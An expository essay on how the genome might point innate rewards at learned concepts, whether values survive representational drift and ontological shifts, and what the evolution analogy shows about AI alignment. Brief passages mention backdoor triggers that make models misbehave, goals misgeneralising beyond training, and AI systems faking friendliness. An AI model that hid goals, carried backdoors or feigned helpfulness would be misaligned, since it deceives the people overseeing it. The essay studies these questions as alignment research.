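People value a coat only as a means of getting warm, but they care about their families for more than warmth. Kulveit thought the genome could also point to sex and love for family relatively easily through bodily variables. Turner didn't see how such variables made love for family easier to specify. He added that family wasn't one of the harder cases, because some relatives are usually close enough to see or hear.

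Turner also granted Kulveit that an early ancestor presumably had a much simpler world model, and that evolution might have built a circuit to detect food in that model. Later species might then have inherited the circuit. Turner didn't find any one possibility like this probable, but together they made him less sure which circuits are simple for a genome to specify.

Turner still wanted evidence that the genome can access abstract concepts, and the example of the armed stranger isn't enough. It shows that a learned concept can set off a bodily reaction, but the danger is physical, the kind the old circuits evolved to handle. Someone's heart may also race when she discovers a fraud, but she could have learned that reaction from losing money before.

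People born unable to feel pain have muted reactions to other people's injuries. This is slightly better evidence for Kulveit's account, which predicts it, but an injury is hardly an abstract concept. To answer Turner, someone would need to find a bodily signal specific to being cheated or outranked. The body has a limited number of signals, and a pounding heart can come from seeing a lion, being cheated or climbing stairs.

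Kulveit's version is close to Byrnes's theory. In both, the genome supplies signals from old circuits, and the brain learns to anticipate them using everything it knows. The main difference is that in Byrnes's theory, separate circuits predict bodily reactions, while in Kulveit's, the world model itself does. Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1995) repeatedly followed certain stimuli with a loud horn. A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides could report which stimuli came before the horn, but her skin showed no sign that her body was anticipating it. A patient with damage to the hippocampus showed the skin response but could not report which stimuli came before the horn. Knowing what is coming and preparing the body for it therefore seem to depend on different circuits, as Byrnes would expect. Kulveit could reply that predictive processing involves predictions at many levels, and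 that each patient had lost those at one level.

### A sketch of the world at birth

Kosoy's proposal puts more into the genome. People would be born with a coarse model of the world, just detailed enough to define the things that reward depends on, such as "other humans". Later learning would add detail to this model but never replace it.

Programmers can easily build such hybrids. They might write into a robot's model that a door is either open or closed and that a closed door blocks the way, and let the robot learn from its camera which doors are closed. Writing in the state of each door would be a mistake, because the robot would crash into any door that somebody later shut.

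In Kosoy's mathematical version, the coarse model has a set of states S₀, a rule for how those states change and what the agent observes, and a reward r for each state. A learned hypothesis has a much larger set of states S, together with a map

ι: S → S₀

that assigns every detailed state to a coarse one. The reward for a detailed state s is then r(ι(s)). This invented example has three coarse states.

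| What a woman has learned to recognise | Coarse state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Her sister is laughing on the telephone | A person is well | 1 |
| Her nephew has a fever | A person is unwell | −1 |
| Bacteria are multiplying in her nephew's blood | A person is unwell | −1 |
| A mannequin has fallen over in a shop | No person is affected | 0 |

Rewards attach to the three coarse states, which exist from the start, so the genome doesn't need to pick out the concept of a nephew. Every hypothesis she considers must include a map back to those states. The third row shows how she could learn about bacteria without losing her concern for her nephew.

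The coarse model can be vague. For example, it might require only that someone who is well today has at least a 50 per cent chance of being well tomorrow. A detailed hypothesis could then put the chance at 99 per cent for a healthy adult and 70 per cent for someone exposed to malaria. Kosoy's broader theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, works with such ranges of probabilities. Learning theories often assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. Kosoy explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that infra-Bayesianism deals with what happens without that assumption. This matters for a small built-in model because it cannot be exactly right.

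The model can be plainly wrong even though it is vague. If a plague left healthy people with a 30 per cent chance of being well the next day, every hypothesis she could form would be false.

The map can also go wrong in a way that no observation would reveal. Suppose two hypotheses make identical predictions about a neighbour, but one maps him to "a person" and the other to "no person". *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* examines a simple case in which two states carry different rewards but look the same in every experiment, so a learner can never find out which reward it received. Alice can reasonably value the lives of people in Africa because she can find out whether they exist and how they are doing, but if she valued the wellbeing of a Flying Spaghetti Monster that had no effect on anything, she could never learn how to help it. The essay's solution is to assign rewards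 only to states that differ in their observable consequences. For a genome, this means the coarse model has to include something about how people look, sound or behave. Kosoy said it was still an open question when such values can be learned, and what an agent should do when they can't.

Kosoy's proposal also depends on innate cues, but it uses them differently from Byrnes's predictor. A face detector responds to a mannequin every time, and keeps training the predictor to treat it as a person. Under Kosoy's proposal, a child might start by mapping the mannequin to "a person" because of its face. But if her built-in model also represents people as moving by themselves, a week of watching the mannequin stand still would count against that mapping, and she could drop it. This requires much more innate structure than training a predictor, because the genome would have to supply a rough idea of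 what a person is as well as a signal that one may be present.

When Turner asked what evidence had led Kosoy to this hypothesis in particular, Kosoy gave mathematical reasons. She believes there is a simple theory of agency, that it should explain how an agent can have goals about things other than its own sensations, and that her account does this better than any alternative she could find. One reply was that an organism might learn to think in line with a simple theory even if its genome didn't directly specify the theory. Kosoy asked in response what "directly specified" meant, which led to her test based on genomes and environments.

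In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman found that five-month-old babies looked longer when a screen appeared to swing through the space where a hidden box should have been. The babies seemed to expect solid objects to go on existing out of sight. A coarse built-in model might include that expectation, but the babies could also have learned it in five months. The chicks that hatched in darkness had no such opportunity to learn, and they still preferred dots that moved like a walking animal, but a simple motion detector would explain that just as well. To support Kosoy, an experiment would have to show that an inexperienced animal has further expectations about whatever moves this way, for example that it will go around a wall and not through it.

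## Whether one mechanism could work in many different minds

Turner lists an *ontological shift*, a change in the basic concepts with which a mind describes the world, among the things that no built-in circuit can detect. He doesn't think the genome contains a routine that detects when a child has learned that dogs are made of cells and transfers her love of her dog to the new description. He didn't know where anyone would begin writing such a routine for a large AI system that keeps learning, and he asked why code like that should exist "in generality across possible models".

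Two minds may both have a concept of a tree but encode it differently. A single mind may keep changing its encoding and its concepts as it learns. Or a mind may have no concept of a tree because it groups things differently. A mechanism that works with an unfamiliar encoding could still fail in a mind that lacks the concept.

### The same concept in different cells

Byrnes's learned predictor copes well with differences in encoding, and for a simple version this can be proved. Let x be the list of activities in the cells that the predictor reads, w its list of weights, t the innate detector's output and η the learning rate. The predictor's output is w · x, which means multiplying each activity by its weight and adding up the results. The weights start at zero, and each experience changes them by the same rule as in the gosling example:

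w ← w + η(t − w · x)x.

Suppose a second mind has the same experiences in the same order, but an experience that produces activity x in the first mind produces Qx in the second. Here Q is a rotation or reflection, a change of coordinates that keeps all lengths and angles the same, such as shuffling the cells.

1. Both sets of weights start at zero, so the second set equals Qw.
2. While this holds, the two outputs are equal, because (Qw) · (Qx) = w · x. Both predictors therefore make the same error, e = t − w · x.
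3. The second set of weights changes to Qw + ηeQx, which equals Q(w + ηex). It is again Q times the first set.

The two predictors therefore always give the same output, even for inputs that are new to both. In the example below, two girls have each seen their sister twice while the innate detector was responding, and the learning rate is 0.5. Negative activity means a cell is less active than usual.

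| | First girl | Second girl |
|---|---|---|
| Activity for her sister | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Activity for a cushion | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Weights after two sightings of her sister | (0.75, 0) | (0.45, 0.6) |
| Response to her sister | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Response to a cushion | 0 | 0 |

The same one-line rule works for the second girl, although she has no single cell for her sister. The rule is fixed before learning and works for infinitely many encodings without any information about which one will develop, so it is at least a starting point.

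The proof doesn't cover encodings that stretch the activity. If the same input x recurs, each update multiplies the error by 1 − η|x|², where η is the learning rate and |x| is the length of x. At a learning rate of 0.5, an input of length 1 halves the error each time. An input of length 3 multiplies it by −3.5, so the error grows with each update.

Real networks differ this much in scale. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports a typical variance of about 0.01 in the activity of Meta's language model Llama, and of 4,000 to 7,000 in Google's Gemma. The standard deviation in Gemma is therefore more than 600 times as large. A designer could correct for this by dividing every input by its length, and many brain areas do something similar by scaling cells' responses to the activity of their neighbours. But uneven stretching would remain a problem,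 because the predictor would learn fastest about whatever a mind encoded most strongly.

The predictor must also be able to detect the concept from its inputs. Suppose a brain represents a friend by activating exactly one of two cells. No pair of weights gives a high output for either cell alone and a low output for both together. A predictor with an extra layer of units could learn the distinction, but that layer would need random starting weights, so two minds would no longer match exactly.

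Even a concept the predictor can read will get the value only if the innate cue tracks it better than it tracks any rival. If a girl's aunts set off an innate detector for warm voices 70 per cent of the time and salesmen set it off 90 per cent of the time, a predictor that can tell them apart will settle at about 0.7 for aunts and 0.9 for salesmen. It will then respond more strongly to salesmen, the wrong concept. So the predictor doesn't need the concept's location in advance, but someone, or natural selection, still has to find a good cue. Turner found no such cue for his example of being cheated, and that case is no easier than before.

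### How closely real networks match

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared way of representing the world as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) proposes a version that closely matches the proof above, in which language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation.

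One test used text *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which a network represents a passage of text. Different networks produce different lists for the same passage. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between pairs of networks, using a million embeddings from each network and no passage common to both sets.

The translator had to meet several requirements at once. Its output had to pass as genuine embeddings from the target network when checked by a second network trained to spot fakes. Translating an embedding there and back had to return the original, and passages that were similar before translation had to be similar afterwards. When the researchers dropped any one of the main requirements, accuracy in their test fell to zero.

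The table shows how often a translated embedding was closest to the right passage. The candidates were 800 tweets, or 8,192 passages in the other tests.

| Material | Accuracy, lowest to highest pair of networks |
|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–100% |
| Questions and answers, to or from a network trained partly on images | 0–72% |

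The highest figures should be discounted somewhat, because three of the networks had developed from the same earlier model. Their embeddings were so alike that one could match the passages with almost no errors and no translator. On medical records, accuracy between networks with different origins ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 attempts to train a translator between two unrelated networks reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for two related ones.

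Still, the result gives some support to the idea that distances in meaning, as in the game Codenames, could locate a concept. Jha and colleagues' method uses such distances for text, but it needs a lot of data. Its accuracy was 1 per cent with only 10,000 embeddings from one of the networks and 81 per cent with 50,000. A genome is too small to hold a large sample of another brain's activity, but a designer could keep an older network in which the concept of a tree has already been found and match each new network to it.

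A designer would want to find a concept in a network and then use it to change what the network does. *Steering* does this by adding a direction to the network's activity, as Cloud and colleagues did when they made a model write about California. In 2025 Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues transferred steering directions from one language model to another, using maps learned from the two models' activity. The transferred directions made models refuse harmful requests and weakened the effect of hidden triggers that made them misbehave.

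Sadeghi and Becker compared how well directions transfer between models for reading and for steering. They fitted linear maps between Llama, Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen on neutral text, then used the maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment. As probes, the transferred directions kept between 81 and 91 per cent of the receiving model's own probe's advantage over chance. For steering, they kept between 44 and 93 per cent of the effect. Steering did worse than probing in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the twelve were inconclusive by thresholds the researchers had set in advance. The maps also fitted the test material less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss.

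Even inside one model, the direction that best detected a concept was rarely the best for steering. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of a simpler direction, the difference between average activity on true answers and on false ones. This is mildly encouraging for Byrnes's mechanism, because his predictor only has to read the cortex. Innate circuitry then issues rewards or triggers reactions, and doesn't have to push cortical activity in a particular direction.

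These experiments cover only a small fraction of possible minds. The networks are nearly all transformers, the standard design for language models, and they learned largely from text that people wrote, much of it probably the same web pages. They might agree because the world has only one sensible set of concepts, or because they all learned their concepts from people. Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks that share a training objective and a type of data.

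### Codes that drift

Once a predictor has found the right cells, those cells may stop representing the concept. In 2021 Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues reported recording the same neurons in the olfactory cortex of mice for weeks while presenting the same odours. On any given day, the activity showed which odour the mouse was smelling. But a classifier trained on the first day's recordings was close to chance after 32 days. Neuroscientists call this change *representational drift*.

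The researchers also made some mice afraid of an odour, but this didn't stabilise the brain's response to it. That is a problem for the idea that the brain's representation of a concept stops changing once the concept matters to the animal. Daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift, but it sped up again when the exposure stopped.

Not every part of the brain drifts like this. In the same year, Tyler Marks and Michael Goard found that the mouse visual cortex's responses to striped patterns barely changed over weeks, although its responses to natural films did. In 2022 Kristopher Jensen, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues reported that neurons in rats' motor cortex and striatum kept stable patterns of activity for weeks when the rats repeated the same movements. If stable cells take their input from cells that drift, something must keep adjusting the connections between them.

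Suppose that each day the girl's activity for her sister overlaps by 0.9 with the previous day's, and the rest has moved to cells that the predictor hasn't used before. A predictor that responds at its full strength of 1 today and then stops learning will respond at 0.9 tomorrow, 0.81 the day after, and 0.04 after 30 days. If the innate detector instead corrects the predictor once a day, with a learning rate of 0.5, each correction closes half the gap to 1, and the response just before each correction settles at about 0.82. With one correction every ten days, it settles at about 0.21.

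Such drift is a problem for Byrnes's account of imprinting, in which the gosling's predictor stops learning after the critical period. The rams that Kendrick raised with goats still preferred goats after three years among sheep. A predictor that had stopped learning couldn't have maintained that preference if its inputs had drifted as fast as the odour code in mice. Either the cells that represent possible mates are more stable, or the predictor keeps learning in some way that living among sheep didn't disturb.

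Continued training by the detector would correct the drift, but every sight of the motionless mother would again count as an error, which freezing was meant to prevent. It also wouldn't help with people one never sees. A man's love for his dead grandmother can last for decades without further corrections from her face or voice.

Michael Rule and Timothy O'Leary described a possible solution in 2022. In their simulations, a cell that reads a drifting code uses its own response as the training signal. When it responds fairly strongly, it strengthens its connections from whichever cells are active, while another process keeps its overall activity within normal limits. In the girl's case, a response of 0.9 is still clearly a response to her sister, so the predictor can treat it as 1 and adjust without the innate detector.

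The method works only if the code changes gradually and many cells carry the same information, so that enough of them still respond correctly at any time. It also preserves mistakes. A gosling that had imprinted on a boot would keep tracking the boot, even if its brain came to represent the boot differently. For a designer, this could be an advantage or a serious danger, depending on what the system valued when the corrections stopped.

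### When a dog turns out to be made of cells

Unlike drift, which moves a concept to new cells, an ontological shift changes what the concepts are. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered an agent whose goal refers to states of its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be defined. He called this an *ontological crisis* and pointed out that the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

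In one approach, he looked for maps in both directions between the states of the old model and the new one, chosen so that the two models behave as similarly as possible. Each new state then takes its value from the old states it corresponds to. Suppose a dog owner's old model has two states, "the dog is well", worth 1, and "the dog is ill", worth 0. Her new model includes bacteria and has a state "infected but still playful". A dog in this state looks well today but will probably be ill tomorrow, so neither old state fits exactly. If the best map makes it 30 per cent "well" and 70 per cent "ill", its value is 0.3.

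Few people in the debate have offered a procedure as definite as this. But a map can match predictions as well as possible and still get the value wrong. The owner might consider an infected dog ill, or consider it well for as long as it enjoys itself, and no forecast of the infection will decide between the two. The procedure also needs two models whose states one can list and compare, and Turner's difficulty is that a neural network doesn't provide such a list. Kosoy's proposal avoids the search for a map because every hypothesis comes with a map back to the built-in model, but that model must be able to define the things that matter.

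Pope thinks no special code is needed. He expects robustness to ontological shifts to emerge in many kinds of learning process, because a learner always has more than one ontology. A child already thinks of her dog as a shape on the sofa, a warm weight, a barking noise and a member of the family, and her values have to work across all of these long before she hears about cells. People also rarely think of one another as collections of cells, since doing so is usually pointless. Another of Turner's readers suggested that a shift only adds concepts that overlap with existing ones. Turner replied that this didn't explain how the mind handles the shift.

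The predictor partly explains why the child still loves Rex after she learns about cells. Her predictor gains new inputs, whose weights start at zero, but she loves him as before because the old concept is still there. If its weight for "Rex" is 1, the total response when she thinks of Rex as a collection of cells is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, the same as before. A slide of his cells under a microscope produces no response, which also seems true to life.

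The response is less safe if the old concept later disappears. As long as "Rex" accounts for the whole response, there is no error to correct, so the predictor learns nothing about the new inputs. If "Rex" fades gradually, and something still trains the predictor, a small error appears and the new inputs can gradually take over. If the old concept vanishes overnight, as it might when engineers replace a large part of an AI system, the response falls to zero because none of the new concepts can produce it. On this account, the transfer depends largely on the overlap between old and new concepts, so a mechanism that works for a child learning biology could fail in a system that changes faster.

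Pope's evidence is that people's morality doesn't collapse when they learn about quantum physics, evolution or neuroscience, and that people born blind aren't morally deficient. Gao pointed out that some people do go through a moral crisis when physics makes them doubt free will. He thought they then go back to examples they are sure about and look for something in their new picture of the world that covers them all. This fits his idea that the genome points to concepts by example, though people could reason this way even if their genome stores no examples.

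We also can't tell from the human cases whether robustness comes from learning alone. A biology student's dog still greets her at the door, and her built-in reactions still respond to it. Her values might survive because any good learner would preserve them, or because innate circuitry keeps training them. To tell which, we would have to switch off the innate signals before the shift, which is easier in an artificial agent than in a person.

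### Concepts that another mind may lack

A predictor can't attach a value to a concept that the mind doesn't have or can't reconstruct. It will instead attach the value to whatever best predicts the cue. Some researchers hope this will seldom matter because the world favours certain concepts that most capable learners will find, an idea called the *natural abstractions hypothesis*.

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell work out when one mind can be sure that another has a matching concept. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but may explain it with different hidden variables, or *latents*. For example, if two newspapers print the winning lottery number and otherwise have nothing in common, either paper alone reveals the number. Once someone knows the number, reading one paper tells her nothing more about the other. They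 call a latent with both properties *natural*.

The proof for the exact case is short. Let X₁ and X₂ be the contents of the two papers and Λ a latent in Alice's model that either paper reveals, so that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Let M be any latent in Bob's model that makes the papers independent once its value is known. Given M, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent, but they are also always equal. If two independent quantities are always equal, neither can vary. M must therefore determine Λ, so Alice's concept can be worked out from Bob's. M may also include other information, and Bob may store it all in a strange format, but M must include the number.

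*Natural Latents* gives the condition for an exact natural latent to exist: the observations must be independent given some quantity that each of them determines exactly. Most interesting cases meet this condition only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell extended their theorems to cover them. A dog is a reasonable candidate, because its bark, smell and footprints each indicate a dog. Death might be another, since almost any part of a dead body shows it. Fraud looks like a much worse candidate, because a competent fraudster makes most of the evidence, taken piece by piece, look exactly as it would if the sale were honest.

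The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions, and a much more capable mind wouldn't. Gao used a coin toss to show how such a mind's concepts could be unfamiliar to people. People treat the toss as random because they can't do better, but a system that could calculate the spin and the air currents would predict how the coin lands, and would have no use for even odds. Gao didn't reject natural abstractions, and said that much of his remaining optimism depended on them. But he also expected such a system to find large regularities that nobody has discovered or that don't fit in a human mind, much as thermodynamics lets physicists predict things that someone without it could not. He worried that the human way of pointing at concepts would fail in such a system because of these regularities.

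A system can gain better concepts without losing the old ones. One that tracks every air current around the coin could still work out whether it shows heads. In practice, though, it could become harder for something as simple as a learned predictor to recover a concept from what the system represents, even if all the information is there.

Networks that learn from different kinds of data give a rough idea of how much minds with different senses might share. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, re-examined a test that Huh's team had used. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and, for each one, found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model and counted how many items appeared on both lists. The average overlap was 13.5 per cent, compared with the 1 per cent expected by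 chance.

When they searched among 15 million items instead, the overlap fell to 0.8 per cent. That is still far above chance, but the drop suggests that the networks agree mainly on broad categories. With few pictures to choose from, both networks may match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. With millions, the vision network finds a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept their level of agreement as the collection grew.

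Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming". *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes work by Gröger and colleagues, who compared the usual scores with those for randomly paired inputs. With that baseline, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with model size, but models still agreed about which items were close neighbours. Koepke's team replied that among only a thousand items, close neighbours still reflect broad categories.

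Koepke and colleagues also found that recent, stronger language models no longer match vision networks much better than their predecessors did. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the match does keep improving if the captions are clean and informative. But they too found that language and vision networks match each other much less closely than networks trained on the same kind of data do.

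These scores may understate how well one innate value mechanism could work in different networks. Two networks can rank neighbours differently and still both contain the same concept. If the vision network sorts cars by angle, a predictor might still be able to read a car's make from the network's activity. But some values depend on fine distinctions, such as whether a friend is happy or just being polite, so it wouldn't be enough for the networks to agree that both scenes contain a smiling person.

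### Rewards and learning rules that move between agents

A designer could try to avoid concepts and reuse the reward function. In 2020 Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Michigan let a computer search for reward functions in small grid worlds. Each agent started from scratch and learned from the current reward function for a whole lifetime. The search then adjusted the function so that later agents would do better at the real task. The reward function's role is roughly that of a genome, which shapes many learners in turn without keeping what any of them has learned.

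The resulting reward functions also helped agents that used a different learning algorithm, and agents whose controls the researchers had changed. If the left button now moves the agent right, a copied habit such as "press left" becomes useless, but a reward for reaching a useful object still works. However, the reward function received information about events in the grid directly, so it didn't have to locate anything inside the agent. In Turner's terms, its signal was accessible from the start, like the cute-face detector's. The experiment therefore shows that one reward can train different learners, but it doesn't test whether the reward could depend on a concept that only the learner has.

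Learning rules can transfer further. In 2025 Oh and colleagues published a rule that a computer had discovered by training a population of agents on many different games. The rule determines how an agent changes its behaviour and predictions after each experience. One version, discovered on 57 Atari games, outperformed any existing rule on those games and leading methods on other sets of games not used in the search.

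This is good evidence that a mechanism fixed before learning can work in many settings, but the rule didn't specify what to value. Every game supplied its own score, so agents with the same rule learned to collect treasure in one game and to shoot spaceships in another. The agents also had broadly similar networks and mostly learned from images on a screen.

Different minds would also need matching cues to end up with the same value. A detector for three dark blobs might lead a system with a camera to care about people, but it would do nothing in a system with only a microphone. Humans have several cues for one another, including faces, voices and touch, which may be part of why blind and sighted people come to care about the same things. A designer would have to supply a suitable cue for each set of senses, then check that systems trained on voices and systems trained on faces had learned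 to care about the same people.

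## What comparisons between brains and machine-learning systems can show

People in this debate cite human beings to support opposite conclusions. Almost everyone grows up to care about other people, so Turner and Pope think the human case can teach designers how to get a similar result in an AI system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), point out that natural selection favoured whatever spread a person's genes, yet people invented contraception. Both observations are correct, but Turner and Pope are comparing AI training with how a person grows up, while Yudkowsky and Soares are comparing it with human evolution.

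### Two ways to match the parts

The *evolution comparison* treats natural selection as the training process and a person as its product. The *genome comparison* treats the genome as a program and the brain as the learner that the program sets up.

| Human case | Evolution comparison | Genome comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training algorithm | Engineers trying out designs |
| Genome | The weights that training adjusts | The code, including the reward function |
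| Learning during life | Something the trained system does in use | Training |
| Adult | The trained system | The trained system |
| Standard of success | Genetic fitness | The brain's innate rewards |

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, prefers to compare the genome to the code for training a program to play Pac-Man, and an adult to the trained program. In this comparison, evolution corresponds at most to an automated search for a few good settings.

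Which comparison people find natural depends partly on how much of the brain they think learns from scratch. If genes supply most of the content of adult minds, the genome looks like a set of trained weights. In reply to a question in CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to this view, which he associates with Steven Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby.

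People's values can also differ from each standard separately. A woman who believes heroin would feel wonderful but is determined never to try it has values that differ from what would maximise her innate rewards. If she also decides not to have children, her values differ from what would maximise her genetic fitness. The forum comment *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution* draws this distinction and predicts that AI systems will stray much less from their creators' aims than people have from genetic fitness.

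### The argument from genetic fitness

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a maze to set out the argument. Designers reward a system for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same score, so the rewards can't distinguish between them. In a new maze with blue doors and red chairs, the system might find its way to a chair. Its ability to navigate would have carried over to the new maze without the intended goal.

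Hubinger and colleagues use *inclusive genetic fitness* as their biological example. It is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an individual passes on through its own offspring and the relatives it helps. Selection for fitness produced human brains, which can make plans, but people don't usually plan to maximise their fitness, and some choose to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues call this example an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to withstand intense scrutiny.

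Soares relies on it more heavily. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily until people invented Oreos and Doritos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to fail similarly once they have more options.

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) gives an example closer to the values at issue here. If your children somehow gave up their genomes, you would probably go on loving them. Parental love spread because it helped to spread genes, but parents love the children themselves. Whether this counts as a failure of training depends on whether one thinks the target was gene copies or well-loved children.

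Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that human kindness depended on the small size of the genome. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, our ancestors had to look like good friends. A complete guide to faking friendship wouldn't fit into a handful of genes, but genes that made people real friends were a simple way to produce the same appearance. *Gradient descent*, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors, can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, which makes the simple solution less necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore wouldn't expect training an AI system in an imitation hunter-gatherer tribe to produce a human sort of friend.

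No experiment supports this account of friendship, and a small genome isn't enough to produce kindness, since lions also have one and routinely kill other lions' cubs. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves cite lions as evidence that human values are unusual even among evolved animals. They also accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions, but nobody knows whether that bias would be strong enough to favour sincerity.

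### Was it a failure of training?

Pope regards a child who grew up on the savannah and a child who grows up near an ice-cream shop as two training runs on different data. Their genomes are similar, but each brain learns from its own experience. Pope therefore rejects the analogy that treats ancestral life as training and modern life as deployment. The modern child tries ice cream, finds it rewarding and learns to want it, as one would expect of a reinforcement learner. In the maze example, by contrast, a single trained system takes a goal from one setting into another.

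Pope also thinks no sensible AI developer would repeat what evolution did. He compares drawing lessons from it to worrying that one's own cars will explode because another company used landmines as hubcaps. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it takes more than 1.2 billion learning steps in 20 years, while selection takes one step per generation. To repeat it, a developer would have to build a learner whose rewards didn't refer to human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process and leave it unsupervised.

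*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* also argues that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so nothing could have rewarded them for thinking about it. But AI systems that learn from human writing do encounter human values during training. This difference bears directly on information inaccessibility.

The essay *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining one historical case shouldn't rule out citing evolution, because by that standard most arguments from past cases would fail. Pope can reply that he excludes a case only when its mechanism is understood and absent from AI development. This is a good defence if developers supervise training and then end it. It is weaker if a system keeps learning from built-in rewards after its release, because such a system would reproduce part of the arrangement he considers absurd.

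Others question whether fitness was ever the target. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Selection favoured traits such as liking sweet food, and people still like sweet food. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that an animal could carry extra copies of its whole genome in every cell with little disadvantage, yet animals generally don't. Selection spreads traits, and extra DNA doesn't by itself help a trait spread. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* makes a similar argument about dogs. Breeders kept the dogs that behaved well around people. The resulting dogs were suited to living around people but had no general aim of maximising copies of their genes.

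These replies correct a common way of describing selection, but they don't solve the problem with the maze. If breeders only saw their dogs with adults, they might have selected for gentleness towards adults, and we still wouldn't know how the dogs would behave with a toddler.

### Judging evolution by its results

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) reverses the fitness argument. Cannell argues that, in terms of reproductive success, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. He would expect to find traces of earlier intelligent species, such as the ruins of cities built by elephants' ancestors, if intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, but there are no such traces.

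Commenters replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, even if this harms the species. Suppose each animal in a population normally leaves one surviving offspring. A new gene gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring than the others, but the carriers use up so much food that everyone's number of offspring falls by 20 per cent times the share of carriers. When half of 1,000 animals carry the gene, the next generation consists of

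500 × 1.1 × 0.9 = 495 carriers and 500 × 0.9 = 450 others.

The carriers' share has risen to 52 per cent, while the population has fallen to 945. Once every animal carries the gene, each leaves only 0.88 offspring, and the population shrinks by 12 per cent per generation. So selection doesn't reliably increase total numbers, although Cannell thinks humans are a success on any reasonable measure.

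Cannell's evidence from the absence of ruins is also weak. Perhaps no other species on Earth became intelligent enough to face the problem. He acknowledges that we wouldn't be here if our ancestors had failed, so we can't infer from our survival how often such species survive.

Success is also hard to assess without a designer whose wishes we know. To show this, Byrnes imagines that a demigod called Ev designed humans 100,000 years ago to have high fitness. She gave them a learning algorithm, an aversion to injury, a liking for sweet food and many other drives. After testing the design in Africa, she left it to run until 2025.

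When Ev comes back, some people take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger drive she gave them, others care intensely about the position of Jupiter, and nobody bids their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. People might later replace DNA with another molecule. Byrnes says Ev could regard this as a neutral change or a catastrophe, because the story doesn't settle exactly what she wanted, and he is confident only that she would be surprised.

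Pope's objection is weaker against this story than against the original argument, because the story treats each human life as a training run. Ev knows every detail of the drives and the learning algorithm, but she still can't predict what people will want once they have transformed their surroundings. However, she also spent 100,000 years without intervening, and Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a big difference. He is less confident in tests before release, because he is still "radically uncertain" about humanity's future even though people have seen a great deal of human behaviour.

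### An existence proof with three parts

Turner looks for a mind that already has the kind of value a designer wants, and asks how it got it. He learned this habit from Pope. If the puzzle is how to make an AI system care about diamonds, some people do care about diamonds, and there must be an explanation of how they came to do so. (A reader doubted the example, because people mostly want diamonds as scarce symbols of wealth. Presumably few of them care about the arrangement of the carbon atoms.)

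Turner and Pope use the same method to reach a more ambitious conclusion. They think the genome provides relatively simple rewards and learning rules, and that caring about others reliably develops from these. If so, engineers might produce stable values without writing them out. They would need to understand how learning produces empathy, but they wouldn't have to recreate the selection pressures that led to it.

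We don't yet know whether simple rewards are enough. Byrnes thinks human compassion depends on an innate circuit that responds to signals about other people's feelings, but no one has identified such a circuit. An engineer who built in only a penalty for pain and rewards for food and seeing faces might leave out the mechanism that compassion depends on.

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says that the human reward function leads to compassion and respect for norms, "at least, sometimes". So at least one reward function can do this in a human brain. But he says nobody knows the right one for a powerful AI agent, and he leaves open whether one exists.

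The difference becomes clearer if we write V(r, L, E) for the values that a learner acquires from reward function r, learning system L and surroundings E. The human case shows that

V(r_human, L_human, E_human) usually includes care for other people.

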